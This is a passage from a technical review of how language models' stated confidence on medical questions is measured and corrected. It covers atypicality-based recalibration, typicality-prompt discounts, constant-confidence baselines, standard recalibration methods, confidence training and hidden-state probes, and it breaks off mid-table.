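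The true densities are unknown, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimated them, for instance by fitting Gaussian distributions to a network's internal representations. They then sorted test inputs by atypicality into equal-sized groups and computed the accuracy and ECE of each group. They tested image classifiers, a text classifier and Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, which classified film reviews, questions and news articles. For models trained on unbalanced data, they grouped examples by the rarity of their class. In all three settings, accuracy fell and ECE rose as atypicality increased.

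Among answers given with similar confidence, those on atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. For example, if the model gave two images a confidence of 0.9, it was more likely to be wrong about the one unlike anything in its training set. This comparison is more informative than comparing accuracy alone, because lower accuracy on unusual inputs is unsurprising.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple model, logistic regression with two classes. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The true probability of class 1 is

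$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) = \sigma(\langle \beta^*, X \rangle), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $\langle \beta^*, X \rangle$ multiplies each number by its true coefficient and adds up the results. Logistic regression estimates the coefficients from $n$ examples. For Gaussian inputs, the negative log density equals $\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so the proof uses $a(x) = \|x\|^2/2$ as the atypicality. This is half the squared distance from the centre of the data.

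Theorem 3.1 assumes that the true coefficients are small ($\|\beta^*\| \le c_0$ for a sufficiently small $c_0$), that the ratio $d/n$ is fixed, and that $n$ is large. It divides the inputs into $K$ equally large groups by atypicality, with boundaries $a_1, \dots, a_{K+1}$. Let $u$ be the model's confidence in class 1, for predictions above one half, and let $G_k$ be the average overconfidence in group $k$:

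$$G_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{P}_1(X) = u) \;\big|\; a(X) \in (a_k, a_{k+1}]\,\bigr]$$

The theorem is that $G_k > G_{k-1} \ge 0$ for every $k$ from 2 to $K$. On average, the model is not underconfident in any group, and its overconfidence grows with each more atypical group. The effect is stronger with fewer training examples.

A one-variable example illustrates the likely mechanism, though it does not prove the general case. With few examples per variable, logistic regression tends to overestimate the size of coefficients. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6. At $x = 0.5$, near the centre, the model's probability is 0.574 and the true probability is 0.562, an excess of 1.2 points. At $x = 2$, the values are 0.769 and 0.731, an excess of 3.7 points. The excess grows because $x$ multiplies the error in the coefficient. At $x = 5$, however, both probabilities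 are close to 1 and the excess shrinks to 2.8 points. This suggests why the proof needs small coefficients, which keep most probabilities away from the extremes.

### Why the result may not carry over to patients

The theorem assumes that the model's formula has exactly the same form as the process that generated the data, which is not guaranteed for a language model answering a medical question. The theorem and the experiments also concern probabilities that a classifier computes, whereas a language model's stated confidence is text that it generates, so an overestimated coefficient does not explain why a chatbot writes "95%".

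Input atypicality also fits the clinical meaning poorly, because it uses whichever class fits the input best. Suppose the earlier stroke presentation, with only psychiatric symptoms, has a density of 0.0001 among stroke patients and 0.01 among psychiatric patients. The formula uses the larger value and gives an atypicality of 4.6, the same as for any psychiatric patient with these symptoms. A doctor who knows the final diagnosis compares the patient with other stroke patients, which corresponds to a score of 9.2. A case that closely resembles the wrong disease may therefore count as typical, even though such cases are the most likely to be confidently misdiagnosed. The measure should work better for a heart attack that causes only vague malaise and fits no disease well.

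For Alpaca-7B, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured atypicality as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole prompt. This score depends on the prompt's wording as well as its content. It rises with each token that the model does not predict with certainty, so a long description of an ordinary patient can score higher than a short description of an unusual one. Asking the model to rate how typical the patient is avoids this problem, but Qin and colleagues found that such ratings did not track calibration error on medical questions.

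### Familiar patterns that lead to wrong answers

Language models make more errors on atypical patients. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on 25 Japanese case reports that two physicians had sorted into four levels of atypicality. GPT-4's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 67% of cases at the least atypical level, then in 44%, 25% and 17% as atypicality increased. Each level contains only four to nine cases, and the paper's list of cases implies five correct out of six (83%) at the least atypical level, rather than 67%. The decline is large with either figure, but the study used a model from early 2024 and did not measure its confidence.

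Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, measured both by writing 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain haemorrhage, but who has no brain. Others give a laboratory value near a well-known treatment threshold and a reason the threshold doesn't apply. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information. At least two of three physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a medical graduate, so that errors would be less likely to come from missing knowledge.

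Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). Asked about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff, a device that does not exist.

To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times and counted how often the answers agreed. They changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which makes no medical difference. The best models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini were more so. But Kim and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could, which tends to make repeated answers agree more, so the method may exaggerate the models' overconfidence.

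They also report much worse Brier scores than on 254 standard clinical knowledge questions. Some of that difference would occur even with perfect calibration. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09, but the score rises to 0.25 if both figures are 50%.

On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. A human judgement that a case is hard is therefore an unreliable guide to where a model will fail. The questions are deliberately strange, so they show that a familiar cue can lead a model to a consistent wrong answer, but not how often this happens with real patients. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier.

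### Missing and conflicting information

Clinicians often have to decide with incomplete information, and a well-calibrated model should be less confident when the missing facts make it less accurate. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions. They first added increasingly strong warnings to the prompts, the strongest of which said the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Stated confidence barely changed, with GPT-5's average falling from 80.9% to 79.8% and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%.

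Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the warnings removed no clinical facts from the questions. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 82.8% to 83.6% for GPT-5 and from 78.4% to 80.4% for GPT-4o, and a calibrated model's confidence should stay steady when its accuracy does. Most of the models were overconfident with or without a warning, which is a clearer failure. Mistral-7B stated over 97% confidence throughout but was right on about half the questions.

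In a second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and scored that choice as correct.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
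| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 picked a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but it made fewer than half as many confident errors because its stated confidence fell by about 12 points from the first experiment. Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 90.8% to 97.0%, even though the options no longer included a correct diagnosis or treatment.

In this experiment, the description of the patient or problem is complete and only the right answer is missing from the list, so it doesn't reproduce a patient with missing information either. A doctor who knows the answer could reasonably object that the information is sufficient and the options are wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will reject every option. That is useful to know, but noticing that a blood test is missing is a different skill.

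*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) varies the clinical evidence itself. Its 45 synthetic cases describe patients with memory problems due to either Alzheimer-type dementia or depression. The evidence favors one diagnosis strongly, favors one moderately or is evenly balanced, and the case is clear, contains conflicting signs or lacks some information. Each case appeared in three differently worded prompts, for a total of 135 trials, 108 of which had a correct answer.

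GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, got 93.5% of these 108 cases right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. But in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type dementia and conflicting signs of depression, its accuracy was only 44.4% and its average confidence 72.8%. In cases with equally moderate evidence but no conflicting signs, its accuracy was 100% and its average confidence 85.0%. Accuracy was thus 56 points lower in the conflicting cases, while confidence was only 12 points lower. These patients resemble the stroke patient with psychiatric symptoms, since their depressive signs suggest another disease. As in the constant-confidence example, the overall figures don't show the overconfidence in this small group.

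However, the 44.4% comes from four correct answers in nine trials, which were only three cases, each worded three ways. Even if all nine trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 19% to 73%, which just reaches the model's stated confidence. The result is consistent with a serious local failure, but the sample is too small to establish its size. GPT-5.5, a newer and larger model, answered all 108 trials correctly with an average confidence of 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Because it made no errors, the test could not show whether it would have been less confident when wrong.

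## Rescaling confidence by how unusual the case is

Lowering every confidence score by the same rule can correct a model's average overconfidence, but a model that was more overconfident on unusual cases will still be too confident on them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore made the correction depend on how atypical the input is, which improved the calibration of image and text classifiers. Qin and colleagues adapted the idea to chatbots by asking them to rate how typical each medical case was. Their correction reduced the ECE in all twelve of their main comparisons, but their figures suggest that most of the gain came from lowering confidence on all cases.

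### Temperature scaling

The starting point is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in their 2017 study of neural networks. It divides every logit by the same number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.64, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10.

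Choosing the temperature requires a calibration set of at least a few hundred questions with known answers. The usual choice is the value that minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ over these questions, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct option. In the example, raising the temperature from its original value to 2 increases the penalty $-\ln p$ from 0.11 to 0.45 if the model's top choice, the first option, is correct, and reduces it from 3.91 to 2.35 if the last option is correct. The higher temperature therefore lowers the average penalty if the last option is correct in more than about 18% of such cases.

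Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, it also preserves the order of the confidences across questions, and therefore the AUROC, though that order can change slightly with more options. The method needs a probability for each option, but a similar correction works for a chatbot that only writes "90%". The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20, dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.10, and converting back gives 0.75.

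### Making the temperature depend on the input

Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped inputs by atypicality and fitted a separate temperature to each group. The more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. Using a single temperature for all groups may make calibration worse for some of them even though it improves the average.

To use this finding, they needed an estimate of each input's atypicality. For ordinary classifiers they took the list of numbers $h$ that the network computes just before its final scores. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training examples of each class $c$, with its own centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes. The atypicality defined in the previous section then becomes

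$$a(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \text{constant}$$

The score is half the squared distance from the input to the nearest class centre, plus a constant. $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the training examples vary a lot. If each input is a single number rather than a list, an input two standard deviations from the nearest centre scores 2 before adding the constant, and one three standard deviations away scores 4.5.

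They also tried the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training set, which doesn't assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution. For Alpaca-7B, they used the score based on the probability of the whole prompt. A news item about Delta Air Lines preparing to file for bankruptcy was among the most typical inputs, with a score of 171.5. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't compute any of these three measures, because they don't have access to the training data, the hidden states or the probability of the prompt.

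Atypicality-aware recalibration mixes the model's probabilities with a fixed score $S_y$ for each class $y$:

$$P_{\text{AAR}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\psi(a)}\; e^{S_y\,(1-\psi(a))}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\psi(a)$ is the weight on the model's own probabilities, which depends on the atypicality $a$, and $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. For a typical input, the weight is near 1 and the model's probabilities hardly change. Suppose two classes have equal scores and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A weight of 1 leaves the confidence at 0.9, a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.75, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 0.5.

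The version they fitted is slightly simpler. It multiplies $\log P(y \mid x)$ by a factor $\phi(a) = c_2a^2 + c_1a + c_0$, adds the class score $S_y$ and normalises the result. The factor acts as the inverse of the temperature, so the temperature varies with atypicality, while the class scores are the same for every input. With nine classes there are 12 parameters, and fitting them takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

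On image classifiers trained with balanced data, the method improved calibration in all atypicality groups and did about as well as a competing method whose temperature function has millions of parameters. On unbalanced data and with Alpaca-7B, it improved both calibration and accuracy. Accuracy can change because the class scores can change which class ranks first, and rare classes received larger positive corrections.

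The medical test used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs labelled by skin tone. The task was to sort skin conditions into nine classes by type and malignancy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method, which did not use the skin-tone labels, with a single temperature for everyone and with a separate temperature for each skin-tone group. Their method was 69% accurate in its worst group, while neither alternative exceeded 63% in any group. Its highest ECE in any group was 0.072, close to the alternatives' lowest of 0.062. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the separate temperatures did poorly because some groups were small, with only 555 calibration images for the two darkest skin tones.

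These results show that the full method works better than temperature scaling, but not how much of the benefit comes from atypicality. The gain in accuracy depends on the class scores, which neither alternative had. A fairer comparison would add class scores to a method with a single temperature.

### Asking a chatbot how typical the case is

Qin and colleagues replaced the statistical estimate with a question to the model. They wrote two prompts. The scenario prompt requests one typicality score for the whole situation, from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical), before the answer and the confidence. The symptom prompt requests such a score for each symptom and sign. A formula then adjusts the stated confidence $c$ using the $K$ typicality scores $A_1, \dots, A_K$:

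$$c_{\text{new}} = c \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{A_k - 1}$$

The scenario prompt produces only one score. A score of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, 0.75 multiplies it by 0.78, 0.5 by 0.61, and 0 by 0.37, so the rule can lower confidence by up to 63% but never raise it. Qin and colleagues took the exponential form from economic models of risk aversion and did not fit it to any data, so using the rule doesn't require questions with known answers.

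The symptom version has two weaknesses in atypical cases, where it should help most. First, averaging dilutes a single unusual finding. If nine symptoms score 1 and one scores 0, a confidence of 0.90 falls only to 0.84. Second, the prompt tells the model to score the symptoms and signs in the question, but a presentation is often atypical because an expected symptom is missing. In a heart attack without chest pain, the model may score the breathlessness and nausea but never the absent pain. If a question contained no symptoms, as in most of PubMedQA, Qin and colleagues set the score to 1.

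Like the statistical measure, both versions may also wrongly rate a case as typical when it resembles another disease, as the stroke with only psychiatric symptoms does.

### Results on three test sets

The main test covered four commercial models and three sets of questions: 1,272 from MedQA, 2,816 from MedMCQA and 500 from PubMedQA. Besides the plain request for an answer and a confidence, Qin and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt, which tells the model to reason in writing before answering. The table gives the ECE for each prompt. For the last two, the ECE is measured after the discount.

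| Model | Test set | Plain | Step by step | Scenario | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MedQA | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.084 | 0.283 |
| | MedMCQA | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| | PubMedQA | 0.251 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.129 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | MedQA | 0.331 | 0.246 | 0.124 | 0.136 |
| | MedMCQA | 0.306 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.305 |
| | PubMedQA | 0.569 | 0.542 | 0.438 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | MedQA | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.293 |
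| | MedMCQA | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.129 | 0.357 |
| | PubMedQA | 0.342 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4-turbo | MedQA | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.114 |
| | MedMCQA | 0.188 | 0.162 | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| | PubMedQA | 0.374 | 0.445 | 0.197 | 0.414 |

The scenario prompt had a lower ECE than the plain prompt in all twelve rows. The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.14, or about 55%, slightly less than the 60% that Qin and colleagues report. The symptom prompt was less reliable, with a higher ECE than the plain prompt in three rows.

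The one exception to the scenario prompt's lead is GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model, on MedQA, the test set with the longest patient descriptions. It was better calibrated there when it reasoned step by step, with an ECE of 0.065. Its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 83.2%, which accounts for the improvement without any change in average confidence. Step-by-step reasoning also gave a better Brier score than the scenario prompt (0.132 against 0.181) and a better AUROC (0.710 against 0.693).

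The PubMedQA results deserve less weight because Claude 3 Sonnet got only 12.8% of those questions right with the plain prompt, while guessing randomly among yes, no and maybe would get 33%. Its score probably reflects something other than medical knowledge, such as answering "maybe" too often or an error in parsing the replies.

Asking a model for a typicality score can also change its answers. Accuracy was lower with the scenario prompt than with the plain one in eight of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a few points. The larger losses came with the symptom prompt, where Gemini's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 55.1% to 38.7%. Some of the change in calibration may also come from the wording of the prompt, but Qin and colleagues don't give the scenario prompt's ECE before the discount, which would show how much.

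Independent replications are hard to find. The published version of the paper adds two small open models, but the same researchers ran these tests. With the scenario prompt, the ECE fell by 32% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and by only 14% to 24% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA dropped from 49.4% to 37.8%.

### Whether a constant would have done as well

Most of these models were overconfident by 25 points or more, so almost any large discount would have lowered their ECE, even if the typicality scores contained no useful information. On MedQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.526, and its average stated confidence was about 0.88 if overconfidence explains all of its calibration error. Multiplying every confidence by 0.6 would have made its average confidence about equal to its accuracy.

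The published Brier scores allow a stricter test. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy $p$ has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. The table compares this benchmark with the scenario prompt's Brier scores on MedQA, using each model's accuracy with that prompt as $p$.

| Model | Brier, plain | Brier, scenario | Brier, one constant | AUROC, plain | AUROC, scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
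| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.363 | 0.262 | 0.250 | 0.553 | 0.530 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.336 | 0.259 | 0.246 | 0.613 | 0.547 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.385 | 0.268 | 0.249 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.670 | 0.693 |

For the first three models, the single constant beats the scenario prompt. Across all six models and three test sets, the scenario prompt beats the constant in only four of 18 comparisons, two with GPT-4-turbo and two with Llama.

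The constant has a small advantage because it uses the accuracy on the test questions themselves. An estimate from 200 other questions of the same kind would typically miss the true accuracy by about 3.5 points, which adds only about 0.001 to the Brier score.

Multiplying the plain prompt's stated confidences by a constant would have left its AUROC unchanged, although giving every answer the same confidence would not rank the answers at all. The scenario prompt had a lower AUROC than the plain prompt in nine of the twelve main comparisons. The symptom prompt had a higher one in eight of twelve, but so did the step-by-step prompt, which uses no typicality scores. Some of the symptom prompt's highest AUROCs also occurred where Gemini's accuracy fell sharply. Across both prompts, including atypicality improved the AUROC in 11 of 24 comparisons, although Qin and colleagues write that it does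 so in most experiments.

Their own analysis offers an explanation. They sorted GPT-3.5's answers by typicality score and found no clear pattern in the ECE. Accuracy rose with typicality on some test sets but stayed flat or fell on others. The model's ratings of question difficulty were not clearly related to its typicality scores either. If the scores are unrelated to errors, discounting by them lowers average confidence but also shuffles how the answers rank by confidence. For example, if a right answer with a typicality score of 0.6 and a wrong one with a score of 0.8 both have a confidence of 0.90, the discount lowers the right answer to 0.60 and the wrong one to only 0.74.

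Typicality may still be useful for calibration. The model generated the scores itself, and doctors did not label which patients in the test sets are atypical, so the results can't show whether the discount made confidence more accurate for those patients. Qin and colleagues suggest examining how a model represents atypicality internally, which Qin later pursued with concept vectors.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) reports that stated confidence was poorly correlated with correctness and warns that judging a method by its ECE alone is misleading. With GPT-4-turbo on MedMCQA, for example, the scenario prompt had less than half the ECE of the step-by-step prompt (0.071 against 0.162), but both had a Brier score of 0.206 because the scenario prompt separated right from wrong answers less well.

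### Applying the discount to a newer model

A fixed discount works only if the model is overconfident by about the right amount. Imagine a newer model that states 0.93 on average and is right 91% of the time. If it gives a case a typicality score of 0.7, the adjusted confidence is

$$0.93 \times e^{0.7-1} = 0.93 \times 0.741 = 0.69$$

If the model is about as accurate on cases with this score as on the rest, rescaling takes it from 2 points overconfident to 22 points underconfident. Even a typicality score of 0.9 would lower its confidence to 0.84, and any score below about 0.96 would leave its confidence further from its accuracy than before. A clinic that sends every answer with confidence below 0.80 to a doctor would send nearly all the cases with a typicality score of 0.7, although nine in ten of the answers are right.

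The numbers are invented. Boie and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-5 series were better calibrated, so a discount that suits a small model may be too large for a bigger one. They also caution that each model expresses certainty in its own way, so differences between model families may partly reflect style. If "90%" from one model corresponds to "80%" from another, the same formula can't suit both.

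Newer models can still be badly calibrated on difficult material. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the first confidence stated for each case had an ECE of 0.340 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.208 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's Brier score was 0.339, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by stating 50% every time, which suggests many confident errors. Discounting the stated confidence would probably have helped. The right discount depends on both the model and the cases, and it can be measured only on cases with known answers.

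### Recalibrating with known answers

Ordinary recalibration measures how much a model's stated confidence needs to be corrected. The simplest method, histogram binning, groups the answers in a calibration set by stated confidence and replaces each group's confidence with its accuracy. If 120 of 200 answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 100% are right, every later answer in that range gets a confidence of 60%.

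Isotonic regression is similar but never lets the corrected confidence fall as stated confidence rises. Suppose answers given at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence are right 55%, 70% and 65% of the time, with equally many answers in each group. The last two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a confidence of 67.5%. Both methods can raise or lower confidence, and they leave a well-calibrated model almost unchanged if the calibration set is large.

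*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* tested the two methods with nine language models on 13 sets of biomedical text tasks, such as extracting relations from text. It measured error with a version of the ECE that gives credit for partly correct answers. The average error was 42.0% for stated confidence and 27.3% for agreement among repeated answers. After recalibration, the best averages ranged from 0.1% to 4.1%. These results can't be compared directly with the 14% average error that remained with the scenario prompt, because the tasks and error measures differ too much.

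The very low errors are also weak evidence that the confidences are useful. When the test questions resemble the calibration questions, replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that confidence almost guarantees a low ECE, even if the stated confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. And a correction fitted mainly on typical patients will still leave the model overconfident about atypical patients if it is less accurate for them at the same stated confidence.

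The choice of recalibration method can affect treatment decisions. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* used language models to predict sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia outcomes. Their raw probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores. But Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve, squeezed the probabilities into a narrow band. On the gastric cancer and acute leukaemia data, this lowered the net benefit, a measure that weighs correct treatment decisions against unnecessary ones, below that of the raw probabilities. Isotonic regression and beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, gave a higher net benefit. Beta calibration did best overall because isotonic regression slightly reduced the AUROC by giving some patients the same probability.

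With known answers, it is also possible to test directly whether typicality scores help. One way is to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the stated confidence $c$ and the typicality score $A$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \gamma A$$

If $\gamma$ is close to zero, the typicality score adds nothing to the stated confidence in this formula. If $\gamma$ is clearly positive, the regression lowers confidence on atypical cases by the amount the data support. Setting $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to zero gives temperature scaling of the stated confidence, with $\beta = 1/\tau$.

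### Training a model to state better confidence

These corrections don't change the model, so they can only use its stated confidence and any scores it adds. Training can make the stated confidence more informative. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 4,000 questions about medical images.

Each question had four versions, which combined either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or reshuffled options that included new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. If seven of ten answers were right, stating 0.7 had no penalty and stating 1.0 had a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. The training also penalised the model if its confidence did not change as much as its accuracy when the black image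 replaced the real one. This teaches it to be less confident when it is only guessing from the text. A further training term kept its answers close to those of the original model.

The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B. All the training questions came from OmniMedVQA.

| Test set | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
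| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On new questions from OmniMedVQA, the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers far better than before, which rescaling by a constant cannot achieve. But its ECE got slightly worse. One reason may be a term that pulls confidence towards 0.5 to stop the model from always choosing extreme values. If the accuracy target $p$ has weight $\lambda$ and this pull has weight $1-\lambda$, the confidence with the lowest penalty is $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)/2$. For MedGemma-4B, $\lambda$ was 0.2, so under these two terms alone, the lowest-penalty confidence would be 0.58 for answers that are right 90% of the time.

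SteerConf, a prompting method that combines a model's confidences under several differently worded instructions, had a much lower ECE on the same test set (0.050) but an AUROC of only 0.693. Senoglu and colleagues attribute this to its confidences clustering near the average accuracy. A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy would look well calibrated for the same reason.

On the two unfamiliar test sets, ECE fell sharply, but AUROC improved much less. On MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning, the trained model's AUROC was close to 0.5. Its Brier score there was 0.257, worse than the 0.179 it would have had by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Training requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that uses a closed commercial chatbot cannot apply the method itself.

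## Reading likely errors from a model's hidden states

Researchers who can run a model on their own hardware can look for signs of error in its hidden states, without retraining the model or asking how confident it is. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether an answer is right. On medical exam questions, probes separate right from wrong answers moderately well, but they do worse when the wording or source of the questions changes. It is also unclear how much they detect errors themselves rather than things that often accompany them, such as a difficult topic.

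### How a linear probe works

Building a probe requires questions with known answers, usually hundreds or more. A researcher runs each question and answer through the model and saves the hidden state at one layer and one word position, often the last token. Each saved state gets the label 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Logistic regression then finds weights that make the following score high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

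$$p = \sigma(\langle w, h \rangle + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A state of (1.2, 0.4) would give 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0 and a score of 0.88. A state of (0.3, 1.0) would give 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and a score of 0.40. A simpler probe requires no fitting. Its weights are the average hidden state of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

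The next step is to test the probe on new questions. All answers to a question must be on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe may do well by recognising questions from its training. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this kind of leak inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

The score looks like a probability but may be badly calibrated. A hidden state often has more numbers than the training set has examples, so the regression can fit the examples too closely and give scores near 0 or 1. A final step therefore recalibrates the scores, for instance with Platt scaling, on additional questions with known answers.

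Probing requires an open model, unless the provider of a commercial model runs the probe. A linear probe can also miss information that does not lie along a straight line. For example, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, found that some layers of Llama 3.3-70B represent a patient's age along a curve, with a jump between 17 and 18.

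### Probes on medical exam questions

The most detailed medical test comes from Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They asked four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether the answer in each pair was medically correct, yes or no. The probe read the hidden state at the end of this prompt. They trained it on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 questions.

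The probe thus evaluates an answer that the researchers supplied. Wrong options written by examiners may look different from a model's own mistakes, so the results don't directly show how well a probe would detect the model's own mistakes.

On textbook-style test questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.80 for Llama-3-8B. These values are slightly inflated because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer using the same test questions, although many layers did about equally well.

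Three signals from the model's output serve as baselines for the probe. Self-evaluation is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the next token after the same prompt. Agreement is the share of three sampled replies that match the model's most probable reply. Token entropy measures how spread out the token probabilities are. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the four styles.

| Model | Probe, as compared | Probe, new questions only | Self-evaluation | Agreement | Token entropy |
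|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe beats agreement and entropy and roughly matches self-evaluation on the two larger models. But outside the textbook style, their comparison includes questions whose textbook versions the probe was trained on. On questions new to the probe, its average falls below the self-evaluation figure for both larger models, though the gap is approximate because the two figures don't cover exactly the same questions. Self-evaluation needs no training, so it doesn't benefit from this overlap, and it requires only token probabilities.

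Entropy and agreement were probably at a disadvantage here. If the model replies "Yes" or "No", both measure how certain it is of that verdict, so entropy is also low when the model is certain an answer is wrong.

The probe's raw scores were badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.135, and isotonic regression, which needs more data, only to 0.234. Even a perfectly recalibrated score would be valid only for a test like this one, in which exactly half of the answers are right. Suppose the recalibrated score is 0.70, or odds of 2.33 to 1. For a model whose answers are right 85% of the time, the starting odds are 5.67 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. If the probe separates right and wrong answers equally well for that model, the odds become 2.33 × 5.67 = 13.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. A clinic would therefore have to recalibrate the probe on its own model's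 answers.

### When the questions change

Mishra and colleagues varied the questions' style, specialty and source one at a time. To test specialty, they trained probes on seven of fifteen specialties and tested them on the other eight. To test source, they applied the MedQA probe to MedMCQA and to the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Test questions | AUROC | Drop |
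|---|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | 0.775 | |
| MedQA, patient's own words | 0.728 | 0.05 |
| MedQA, internet slang | 0.696 | 0.08 |
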